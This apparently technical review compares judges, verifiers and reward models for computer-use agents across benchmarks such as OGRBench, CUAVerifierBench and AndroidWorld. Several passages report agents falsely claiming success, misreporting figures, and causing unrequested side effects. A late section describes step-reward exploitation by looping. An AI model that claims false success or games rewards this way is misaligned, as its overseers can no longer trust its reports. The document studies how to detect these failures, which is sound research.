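OGRBench, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, covers more kinds of software. Its 1,409 attempts come from five benchmarks, with 741 on Ubuntu, 213 on Windows, 190 on the web, 188 on Android and 77 on macOS. Several families of agents produced them, and about half succeeded. Li and colleagues used the set to compare their own multi-stage judge, OS-Themis, with versions of the DigiRL and ZeroGUI designs. They tried each design with eight models:

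| Judge model | DigiRL precision | DigiRL recall | ZeroGUI precision | ZeroGUI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.9% | 80.6% | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.6% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% | 51.9% | 89.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 89.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 2.9% |
| Mean of all eight | 61.3% | 53.5% | 85.8% | 57.4% |

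The mean precision for the DigiRL design counts GPT-5-mini as zero, although that model accepted nothing and its precision is therefore undefined. Without GPT-5-mini, the mean is 70%. The "ZeroGUI" judge in this test received only the last two screenshots, whereas the one that Yang and colleagues built receives all of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about judges that read a whole recording.

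The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of design. With the DigiRL design, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B accepted about 56% of failures, while GPT-5 accepted only about 1% but rejected nine in ten successes. A team that copied a published design but used a different model could get a very different reward.

On Android, the four Qwen3-VL judges with the same design and no separate thinking mode accepted 87% to 98% of successes, but their precision was only 61% to 67%. One would expect this from a judge that checks screens one by one until one looks right.

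### Whose labels are right?

OGRBench takes its labels from the benchmarks' scripts, so if a script wrongly rejects an attempt, a judge that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. The earlier audit of benchmark failures found that 10.7% were completed tasks that the check had rejected. If the same were true of OGRBench's 709 failures, 76 of them would really be successes. A perfect judge would accept all 76 and have a measured precision of only 90%, so it would score lower than a judge that made the same mistakes as the scripts.

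OGRBench is still useful for detecting large differences, such as 59% versus 86% precision for two versions of a judge. It is much less useful for choosing between two judges that both score around 90%.

Human labels avoid the scripts' errors, but experts sometimes disagree with each other. For AgentRewardBench, a second expert labelled one agent's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. A judge that matches one expert's labels 90% of the time may therefore already agree with that expert about as often as another expert would.

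Sun and colleagues had three people label every attempt. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers settled the label after discussion. Most of the benchmark's 284 hardest attempts came from these disagreements. The best judge model was right on fewer than 70% of them, and the judge models averaged 52%. People also found these attempts hard to label, so the low scores probably reflect both unclear cases and weak judges.

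Some disagreements are about what success means. Sun and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the software. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they forgive small slips such as rounding $5.95 to $6. If an agent moved the dentist appointment and the calendar program sent Sam an automatic invitation, people following these two sets of rules might well disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

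Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues obtained more certain failures for *AgentHorizon* by having people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. One instruction might be to move an appointment to Monday at 10:00, and the other to move it to 11:00. Swapping the two recordings gives two attempts that look competent but don't do what the instruction asks. Reviewers confirmed all 850 failures made this way.

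The successes were harder to confirm. The researchers dropped 327 of the 850 recordings meant to show a completed task because they could not resolve the reviewers' concerns. People made these recordings to demonstrate the instructions, so it is not surprising that agents' attempts are difficult to label.

### Judging longer recordings

The finished *AgentHorizon* has 1,373 pairs of an instruction and a recording, and the median recording has 121 steps. The researchers put 528 of the pairs in a harder set, based on how often three other models misjudged them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

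| Single-pass judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 38.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 15.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 19.3% | 68.6% |

Qwen and Gemini have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini would probably be a better source of reward for an agent that usually fails, because false positives do more harm when most attempts are failures. GPT-5.5 may have been at a disadvantage because, unlike the other two, it did not receive screenshots merged in groups of four. On the easier set, Qwen reached 96.0% and GPT-5.5 84.4%.

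People made all these recordings, so the test doesn't include an agent's false claims of success. It mainly measures whether a judge can find a small but decisive difference in a long recording. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues also let the models search the recordings with tools and choose which screenshots to open. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the harder set rose to 80.9%, the best result of any judge, while Qwen's fell to 70.4%.

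## Giving the judge better evidence

Several groups have designed how a judge model searches for evidence, rather than letting it search a recording as it likes. Some designs specify what the judge should look for in the recording. Others provide evidence the recording lacks, either a picture of the finished task or a look at the live software.

### Writing the criteria before looking at the attempt

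Rosset and colleagues built Microsoft's Universal Verifier for web tasks. It starts with a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth a few points each. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone. In early versions, a single request produced both the rubric and the scores, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

For the dentist task, the rubric might give three points for an appointment on Monday at 10:00 with no copy left on Friday, and three for an email that tells Sam the new time. It shouldn't give points for anything the user didn't request. One early rubric gave points for ticket information and links, when the task was only to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. As a result, a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The same attempt scored 5 out of 6 under the improved rubric and passed.

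The verifier also shouldn't deduct points twice for the same mistake. In another task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if such a flight exists. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

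$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply.

Next, a model scores every screenshot against every criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If two score equally, it prefers the later one. Scoring against each criterion could help with the earlier inbox screenshot whose offline notice WebJudge might miss. The model also compares that screenshot with the criterion that Sam has the email, which gives the screenshot a better chance of reaching the judge.

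The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text, then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can expose false claims, and the screenshots take precedence. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the paper's abstract on the screen gave 2.8%.

Another pass checks for side effects that no rubric would list in advance. For example, a user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery options for a vehicle part, and the agent put the part in a shopping cart.

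Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This outcome verdict can differ from the process score. Suppose the mail program requires a password the agent doesn't have. If the agent moves the appointment and clearly reports the obstacle, it can earn full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because Sam didn't get the email.

Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria this way takes 65 requests, although most of them can run at the same time.

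### How much the rubric design helped

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which consists of two sets of attempts with human labels for process and outcome. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The same small agent, Fara-7B, made all the attempts.

| Design | Model | Failures accepted (140 set) | Successes rejected (140 set) | Failures accepted (106 set) | Successes rejected (106 set) |
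|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | – | – |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | – | – |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier had by far the lowest false-positive rates, but it rejected almost a third of real successes. That is often a good trade for training. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the rates on the larger set imply that 88% of the Universal Verifier's rewards would go to real successes, compared with 25% for WebJudge with its usual o4-mini. On the smaller set, the figures are 49% and 20%, so when an agent succeeds this rarely, even a false-positive rate of 8% would leave about half of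 the rewards going to failures.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the verifier's design rather than its stronger model. The table only partly supports this. On the larger set, giving WebVoyager's judge GPT-5.2 cut its false-positive rate from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. WebJudge showed the same trade-off.

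Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more convincing. The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures and rejected fewer successes than WebVoyager's judge when both used GPT-4o, and than WebJudge when both used o4-mini. But with GPT-4o it still accepted 36% of failures. Reducing that rate to near zero required both the verifier's careful design and a strong model.

The true false-positive rate may also be higher than 1%. The expert who designed the verifier tested successive versions on the 140 attempts, so the 1% may partly reflect tuning to that set. The set is also small. The published rates imply that it contains about 59 failures, and a verifier with a true false-positive rate of about 5% could still make no mistakes on that many.

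The labels for the smaller set favour the verifier in another way. The annotators first judged each attempt independently, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise their labels. They changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The table uses the revised labels. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts originally labelled successes, though it accepted only 5% of those originally labelled failures.

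Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had credited an agent with correctly filtering a list of used Porsches, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and these annotators didn't read the other judges' reasons. The verifier's true rate of missed successes on this set is probably between 31% and 62%.

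### Can an AI agent design the verifier?

The Universal Verifier contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The expert wrote and refined them over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then deleted the prompts and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones, using the existing code and the general design principles. The system automatically undid any change that raised the false-positive rate, and a second agent checked that the new prompts didn't simply contain memorised test examples.

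The measure of success was Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The AI agent reached about 0.55 in roughly a day, while the expert had reached about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual mistakes. The expert had drawn broader lessons from similar mistakes, such as the need to separate minor flaws from critical failures, and these lessons produced the largest gains.

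When the AI agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them. Its most useful change was to include the rubric score in the request for the outcome verdict. If an attempt had earned at least 95% of the points, the model had to name a specific critical problem before rejecting the attempt. This improvement is somewhat uncertain, because identical prompts gave κ values from 0.64 to 0.71 in different runs.

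### Checking milestones

Li and colleagues designed OS-Themis to counter evidence dilution, where many successful steps hide one decisive failure. It splits the judge's work among four roles, each a separate prompt to a vision-language model:

- The Selector chooses the steps that matter, called milestones. For each one, it states what should have happened and why the task requires it.
- The Verifier checks one milestone at a time, using the screenshots from just before and just after the step. If the milestone failed, it describes the visible evidence.
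- The Reviewer looks for missing milestones, lenient criteria and weak evidence. It can send questions back to the Selector and Verifier, for at most two rounds.
- The Judge gives the final verdict after reading the whole exchange.

For the dentist task, the Selector might choose the steps where the agent saved the new date, addressed the email and clicked "Send". The Verifier could pass all three. The Reviewer might then point out that no milestone covers the old Friday entry, or that a closed message window doesn't prove that the email went out.

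In a real example, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The individual steps looked right, and a verdict at that point would have wrongly accepted the attempt. The Reviewer raised concerns about capital letters, an unsaved file and the cursor's position. The Selector and Verifier examined these concerns, and the Judge correctly rejected the attempt.

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-235B for every role. The last column is calculated from the precision, the recall and the numbers of successes and failures in OGRBench.

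| Version | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6% |
| No Selector, so the Verifier checks every step | 79.7% | 88.9% | 22% |
| No stated goal for each milestone | 84.6% | 90.0% | 16% |
| No Verifier, so every milestone counts as met | 77.2% | 90.1% | 26% |
| No Reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 15% |
| No Judge, so every milestone must pass | 89.7% | 5.0% | 1% |

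Checking every step made the system more lenient, probably because each extra step the agent performed correctly counts as a small point in its favour. The Selector is meant to prevent this dilution.

The bottom row shows why a simple checklist of steps makes a poor outcome reward. Agents often click the wrong thing and then recover. A system that requires every milestone to pass fails these attempts even when the agent completes the task, and it rejects 95% of successes.

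The Reviewer's instructions also matter. When Li and colleagues asked the Reviewer for constructive suggestions instead of a strict audit, precision was 88.7% and recall 86.4%. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with the strict version, which they kept for its higher precision.

Across eight models, OS-Themis had a mean precision of 90.9% and a mean recall of 70.4%, compared with 85.8% and 57.4% for the two-screenshot "ZeroGUI" judge. With the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both had a precision of 86.3%, but OS-Themis had higher recall.

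OS-Themis did much worse on AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled set of web attempts. With Qwen3-VL-235B, its precision was 76.1% and its recall only 54.4%, while plain judges based on Qwen3-VL models had recalls between 74% and 82%. The earlier formula gives a ρ − α of about 0.48 for OS-Themis, compared with 0.52 for the benchmark's scripts and 0.70 for the plain GPT-4o judge.

Li and colleagues' main explanation is that many of the successful attempts came from an agent that recorded its actions but not its reasoning, which doesn't suit their design. If so, OS-Themis depends more on the agent's own account than one would like, and a team that trains a different agent may get a very different recall.

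On average, each verdict takes 14 requests, about 165,000 input tokens and nearly two minutes. The earlier example of a training run with 800,000 verdicts would therefore need about 132 billion input tokens. The delay matters less than the number of tokens. Li and colleagues' 64 simulated phones took 57 minutes to complete a batch of attempts, and the judge can assess finished attempts while the phones start new ones.

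### Showing the judge a finished example

For phone tasks, *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a screenshot of the completed task, with the important parts marked, to use like an exam answer key.

To make the reference, GPT-4o attempts the task, and a filter removes attempts that don't appear to match the instruction. The last screenshot of a successful attempt becomes the goal state. The system then numbers the elements on the screen, a model picks the ones that matter, and the system draws boxes around them. For the calendar half of the dentist task, these would be the date, time and title of the appointment.

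During training, the judge receives this annotated picture, the agent's current screen and the list of actions so far. It can give a verdict after any step, so an attempt can end as soon as the agent reaches the goal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 attempts at AndroidWorld tasks. Its mean accuracy over four judge models was 91.5%, compared with 77.6% for the best of three earlier designs. They also removed parts of the judge's input:

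| What the judge received | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and actions, without a reference | 64.4% | 76.8% |
| Also an unmarked reference screen | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| Marked reference and current screen, without actions | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Everything | 90.2% | 92.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the reference picture, and the boxes added two or three points. With all the evidence, the small Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without a reference, which scored 87.9%. Good evidence can therefore make up for a weaker judge, which matters when a grader has to give hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

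The judge was also fast enough for training. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, collecting attempts for one training step took 2,342 seconds on average with GSAR and 2,755 seconds with AndroidWorld's scripts. Both methods checked the task after every action, and the scripts had to query the phone each time.

The drawback is that a task can end in more than one acceptable way. An agent might leave the calendar in the weekly view while the reference shows the daily view. A judge model may well disregard that difference, but it would have more trouble if the agent had deleted the old appointment and created a new one with a slightly different title. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only one final state per task.

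A single picture also can't cover the whole dentist task. If the reference attempt ended in the mail program, the picture shows the sent message to Sam but not the calendar. The judge would have to infer from the list of actions that the agent had moved the appointment.

Deletions pose a similar problem because they leave nothing on the screen to mark. If the task is to answer a question, the judge may reward the agent when the right information appears, before the agent has answered.

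The references can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the automatic marking was correct for 91.5% of 82 tasks, but they counted all 15 deletion tasks as correct because these needed no marks. For the other 67, the figure is about 90%. They checked the marks, not whether the reference attempt had succeeded. A failed attempt that passed the filter would become the reference for its task, and the judge could then reward the same failure every time.

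People also had to complete some of the harder tasks by hand because GPT-4o couldn't. A strong agent might learn the most from these tasks.

### Sending an agent to look

If the agent never opened the outbox, rubrics, milestones and reference screens can't show the judge that Sam's email is stuck there. The remaining option is to open the outbox after the attempt.

In ProRe, Dai and colleagues' system, a general-purpose model reads the instruction and writes a short probing task, which a second agent then carries out in the live software. When the instruction was to set a timer without starting it, the probe was to confirm that the timer showed the right time and wasn't running. For the dentist task, the probes might be to find the dentist appointment in the calendar and the latest email to Sam in the sent folder.

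The second agent turns both the original recording and its own findings into short claims, such as "the appointment is on Monday at 10:00". The general-purpose model looks for claims that confirm or contradict each other and decides whether the task succeeded.

The idea relies on probing being easier than carrying out a task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the probes and 53.6% of ordinary tasks, and the probes took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for ordinary tasks. The gap in completion rates was wider on a second phone benchmark, AndroidLab, at 65.9% for probes and 27.5% for ordinary tasks. Still, about a third of the probes failed on each benchmark.

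ProRe's accuracy on AndroidWorld attempts averaged 93.7% across three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read recordings. Accuracy understates the improvement, because one of the agents succeeded on only 7.9% of tasks. A judge that rejected all of that agent's attempts would have been right 92.1% of the time.

For the strongest agent, the judge without probing accepted about 94% of successes and 16% of failures. The standard version of ProRe accepted the same share of successes but only 7% of failures, which is a real improvement.

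The quality of the second agent is crucial, because an agent that looks in the wrong place produces misleading evidence. When Dai and colleagues used the small Qwen3-VL-4B for the probes, accuracy fell to 85.7%, below the 88.8% they measured with no probing.

The probes can also be wrong. In one published example, the task is to read expenses from a text file in a notes app and enter some of them in a separate expense app, but the probe checks for the entries in the notes app. Another task is to delete one expense, and the probe searches for that expense. The search would find nothing even if the agent had deleted every expense, so the judge would have to notice the damage in the original recording.

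Each ProRe verdict costs about 6.3 cents, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for the judges that only read recordings. For 800,000 verdicts, that is about $50,000 instead of $8,000 to $14,000.

### A verifier with more tools

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets one agent, the verifier, plan and carry out the whole inspection. The paper's system, VAGEN, gives the verifier tools to open any screenshot from the recording, run commands in the computer's terminal, run Python code, and operate the software with a mouse and keyboard.

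The verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. Another model writes the summary and leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, which may be mistaken. If this evidence isn't enough, the verifier looks at earlier screenshots, and it checks the live software only if it still can't decide. It then returns a verdict and a confidence level.

One task was to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent tried to click the switch, but the menu closed. The agent then claimed success. No screenshot showed whether the switch had moved. The verifier opened the menu, found the switch still off, confirmed this with terminal commands and rejected the attempt.

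Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with six other judges on 361 OSWorld tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all of them. On attempts by a strong agent, VAGEN was 92.9% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the best other judge. The reported precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 11% for VAGEN and 24% for that judge. On attempts by a weaker agent, VAGEN was 93.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best other judge.

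These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Because of limits on input length, the judges that received many screenshots got only the last 15, while VAGEN could open any of them. Two people rechecked the attempts that OSWorld's scripts had rejected, but nobody rechecked the accepted ones. If a script had wrongly accepted an attempt and VAGEN correctly rejected it, the comparison would count this as VAGEN's mistake.

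A test that removed some of VAGEN's tools gives better evidence that live inspection helps. VAGEN's accuracy, measured against the scripts' verdicts on the strong agent's attempts, was 83.1%. It fell to 78.5% when all three tools that interact with the software were removed, to 79.4% when only the mouse and keyboard were removed, and to 82.0% when only the terminal and Python were removed. So most of the benefit came from looking around the interface as a person would. This is encouraging for closed apps, where a verifier can't read the files.

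Cui and colleagues also argue that verifying is easier than doing because Claude solved 55.9% of the tasks but judged 83.1% of attempts correctly. The comparison is weak because a verdict has only two possible values, and a judge that accepted every attempt would have been right 55.9% of the time. ProRe's comparison of probes with ordinary tasks is fairer.

VAGEN's verifier takes about 17 steps to check each attempt, while the strong agent needed about 28 to do the task. If the verifier's steps and the agent's steps take similar time, each machine stays busy about 60% longer. With a judge that reads recordings, the machine can start a new attempt straight away.

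### When looking changes the result

A verifier that can operate the software can also change the result it is checking. Suppose the first agent's email to Sam is still waiting to be sent because the mail program was offline. When the verifier opens the program, the program may reconnect and send the email. The verifier then finds it in the sent folder and accepts an attempt that had failed. A careless verifier could also press "Send" on a draft, or move the appointment while trying to read its details.

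ProRe deals with part of this problem when it compares claims, by requiring the model to discard any claim about something the second agent caused, such as an accidental save. This works only if the model can tell which agent made the change, and it doesn't undo the change.

When Cui and colleagues ran several inspections of the same attempt, they told the verifier to read without changing anything and used a second model to help enforce the rule. The results were only slightly worse without the restriction, which suggests that harmful changes were rare in their tests. But an instruction doesn't technically prevent changes, and they recommend running verifiers in isolated environments with limited permissions. Restoring a saved copy of the machine before each inspection would be safer still, but they found that this was slow and took a lot of storage.

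VeriCUA, the system by Wang and colleagues, never writes to the software it inspects. It makes tens of requests for each attempt and costs roughly ten times as much as a judge that makes one. When it has only a recording and finds no evidence for a requirement, it abstains. Access to the live software can fill such gaps, but only where developers can add the necessary inspection tools.

### Where the labour goes

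Each of these designs gives the judge information that the author of a scripted check has but a plain judge lacks. Rubrics and milestones specify what the task requires, a reference screen shows the result, and live inspection gives access to the software's state.

They also move most of the human work from individual tasks to the design of the system. Three weeks of full-time work on the Universal Verifier's prompts would be about 120 hours. Each OSWorld check took two hours to write and examine, so the same time would produce about 60 checks. Once its prompts are written, the verifier can grade any number of web tasks, though people still have to label attempts to find out how well it works.

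A model's inferences about a task are less dependable than the task author's knowledge of it. Like the models that generate scripted checks, a model that writes a rubric or a probe can misread an ambiguous instruction, and no person reviews its interpretation for each task.

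## Training a reward model and rewarding single steps

Developers can train a reward model on labelled attempts instead of giving an existing judge model better evidence. Most of the expense is in labelling the attempts, since the trained model is inexpensive to run. The model can also score single clicks, which gives an agent useful feedback even when an attempt fails.

### Predictions, losses and labels

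An outcome reward model estimates the probability $R$ that an attempt succeeded. With a label $y$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training typically minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y\log R + (1-y)\log(1-R)\,\right]$$

If the attempt succeeded, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

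A process reward model can apply the same loss to single steps. *CUARewardBench* defines a correct step as one that raises the probability of completing the task, so a step can be correct in a failed attempt or wrong in a successful one. Other models predict progress as a number between 0 and 1 and are trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and labelled progress.

Labels can come from scripts, people or stronger models. A script can label any number of attempts at the tasks it covers, but it inspects only the final state and can't tell which click went wrong. People can label both outcomes and steps, but slowly. A stronger model is cheaper, but the reward model then learns its mistakes too. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, measured this effect for steps on Android phones, with experts checking 100 labels from each source:

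| Source of the labels | Labels correct | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% |

### Outcome models from WebRL to OS-Shepherd

WebRL's outcome model dates from 2024. According to Cui and colleagues, judges of this type receive the instruction, the list of actions and the final screen. On the dentist task, the final screen might show the sent email, but the model would have to infer from the actions that the appointment had moved.

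In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read every screenshot from an agent's attempt at a task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, using GPT-4o's labels for 860 attempts at tasks in the Chrome browser. The judge gives a verdict on the whole attempt and marks where the agent first went wrong. On OSWorld attempts, its precision was 73.9%, compared with 20.0% for the same model before training and 74.6% for GPT-4o. Training it to describe what changed between screenshots accounted for almost three points of its precision.

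GUI-Critic-R1 and UI-Genie, also from 2025, score single steps. GUI-Critic-R1 looks for errors before the agent carries out an action. Li and colleagues criticise both, along with other trained reward models, as costly to build and poor at generalising.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained the two OS-Shepherd models, released in 2026, on a much larger and more varied set of attempts. They had several strong judge models score each attempt and kept it only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of attempts met this standard. Rerunning a single judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, and the filter removes much of this randomness. It can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and it probably discards many of the hardest attempts.

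The larger OS-Shepherd model correctly judged 85.6% of the attempts in Sun, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge. On the hardest attempts, OS-Shepherd scored 62.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, and OS-Shepherd accepted about 40% of the failures as successes.

Its advantage is that it costs 30 to 60 times less per verdict than Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about 10 cents. The 800,000 verdicts in the earlier example of a training run would cost between $1,300 and $2,600, instead of nearly $80,000 with Opus.

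### Unfamiliar software and a changing agent

Sun, Liu and colleagues concluded that their judge generalises well beyond Chrome, because its precision stayed near 70% on professional and office software. They didn't report recall, but they did report that 90.5% of the judge's rejections on OSWorld were right, and their results imply that about 19% of attempts succeeded. Together with the precision, these figures give a recall of roughly 55% to 60%.

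*CUARewardBench* later tested the judge on attempts in ten categories of software. The judge accepted 28 of 139 successes and 12 of 133 failures, so its precision was 70.0%, its recall was only 20.1%, and ρ − α was 0.11. With the same prompt, the untrained Qwen model had a ρ − α of 0.20, so by this measure the training had made the judge worse.

The benchmark's developers blame the narrow training data, and the results for each kind of software support this explanation. The published figures imply that the judge accepted 8 of 16 successes in Chrome but only 20 of 123 elsewhere. If an agent learned a new program from this judge, about five in six of its successes would receive no reward, a problem that precision alone would not reveal.

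Unfamiliar software may not be the only cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the judge on attempts by UI-TARS and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same two agents that produced its training data. *CUARewardBench* used seven agents, human labels and tasks that were neither very easy nor very hard. The Chrome result may also overstate how well the judge performs, because both the training data and the benchmark drew their Chrome tasks from OSWorld.

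A reward model can also become outdated during a training run. Early on, an agent attempting the dentist task might never reach the mail program. Later, it might complete every step but write to Samira instead of Sam. A reward model trained only on early attempts has had few examples of failures that look so much like success. Sun, Cheng and colleagues used attempts from five families of models so that OS-Shepherd would not learn one agent's style. That should help, but some new kinds of failure will probably still need new labels.

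### One wrong click in ten steps

Hu and colleagues describe tasks of 50 to 200 steps in which the only reward comes at the end. Working out how much each step helped or hurt that reward is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps on the dentist task and makes one wrong click, choosing Samira from the contact list. Two of the eight attempts in its GRPO group succeed, so each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

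| Step | Action | Advantage from the outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Finds the appointment, moves it and saves it | −0.58 each | 1 each |
| 7 | Opens a new email | −0.58 | 1 |
| 8 | Chooses Samira instead of Sam | −0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | Writes the new time in the message | −0.58 | 1 |
| 10 | Clicks "Send" | −0.58 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, training on this attempt makes moving the appointment and choosing Samira less likely by the same amount. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent trained this way, with a single advantage applied to everything the model writes during an attempt.

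Comparing attempts can still identify the mistake. If all eight attempts open the calendar the same way, the two positive advantages and the six negative ones cancel for that action. If all six failed attempts chose Samira and both successful ones chose Sam, training clearly favours Sam. But if the six failed attempts each fail for a different reason, only one advantage of −0.58 counts against the click on Samira.

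Step rewards show directly which step was wrong. If the agent normally earns 0.8 per step, a method that subtracts this expected reward from the actual one gives a right step +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. The rewards still depend on how people label the steps. In the table, "Send" earns nothing because it continues the earlier mistake, and a strict labeller might also reject step 9.

Step scores can be combined with GRPO. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to score the steps of a finished attempt, then uses the scores to adjust GRPO's advantages.

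### GUI-Shepherd

Chen and colleagues' process reward model, GUI-Shepherd, receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and predicts whether the action is correct. Its training set has 52,000 steps, half of them correct. The steps came in equal parts from attempts in the AndroidWorld environment, which show the situations that arise during long tasks, and from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone screens that covers more apps. People labelled every step, and the developers left out any marked "unsure". GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label, and the model learned to write its own explanation before judging an action.

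Chen and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a second model predicts future reward and the agent learns from the difference between prediction and result. The reward at each step was a weighted sum of GUI-Shepherd's verdict and a smaller technical check that the software could read the action:

$$r_t = w_p\,R_{\text{step}}(I, s_t, a_t) + w_f\,R_{\text{format}}(a_t)$$

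Here $I$ is the instruction, $s_t$ is the screen and $a_t$ is the action.

With GUI-Shepherd, the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%. Two agents trained with outcome rewards, one with PPO and one with a form of GRPO, both reached 37.0%. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so GUI-Shepherd's lead of 3.5 points is about four tasks, and a second training run could easily change it.

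The competitors' rewards came from AndroidWorld's scripted checks, which judge whole attempts precisely. This makes the result more impressive, because a fallible model that judges single steps did better. But GUI-Shepherd's training data included 26,000 human labels collected in AndroidWorld itself, an advantage the competitors lacked. The experiment shows that step labels can be valuable on familiar software, but not that GUI-Shepherd could train an agent on apps missing from its own training data.

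A process reward model can also help without further training of the agent. When the agent proposed three actions at each step and carried out the one GUI-Shepherd scored highest, it succeeded on 37.9% of the tasks. *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out that this approach doesn't improve the agent itself, and that the agent immediately carries out any wrong choice the reward model makes.

### Earning rewards without finishing

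In the ten-step example, the agent earns eight points out of ten although Sam never hears about the appointment. An agent could earn even more by not finishing the task. Completing it in ten correct steps earns ten points, but an agent that keeps reopening the appointment to check it might earn 15 points in 15 steps.

GUI-Shepherd's reward is open to this kind of exploitation because it has no term for final success. Chen and colleagues limited attempts to 15 steps and counted loops and needless detours as wrong in their written criteria. The agent's success rate rose, so exploitation evidently didn't dominate its behavior. The risk of exploitation would be higher with a longer run or a reward model that is worse at spotting pointless steps.

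Potential-based reward shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes in progress. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that measures how close a state is to the goal. The reward at each step becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Take γ = 1 and suppose that moving the appointment raises the potential from 0 to 0.5. The agent earns 0.5 for moving it and loses 0.5 for moving it back, so repeating the two actions gains nothing.

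Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. An agent that stopped after moving the appointment would therefore keep its 0.5. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends. The extra rewards then add up to the same total in every attempt at the task, and only the original reward distinguishes success from failure.

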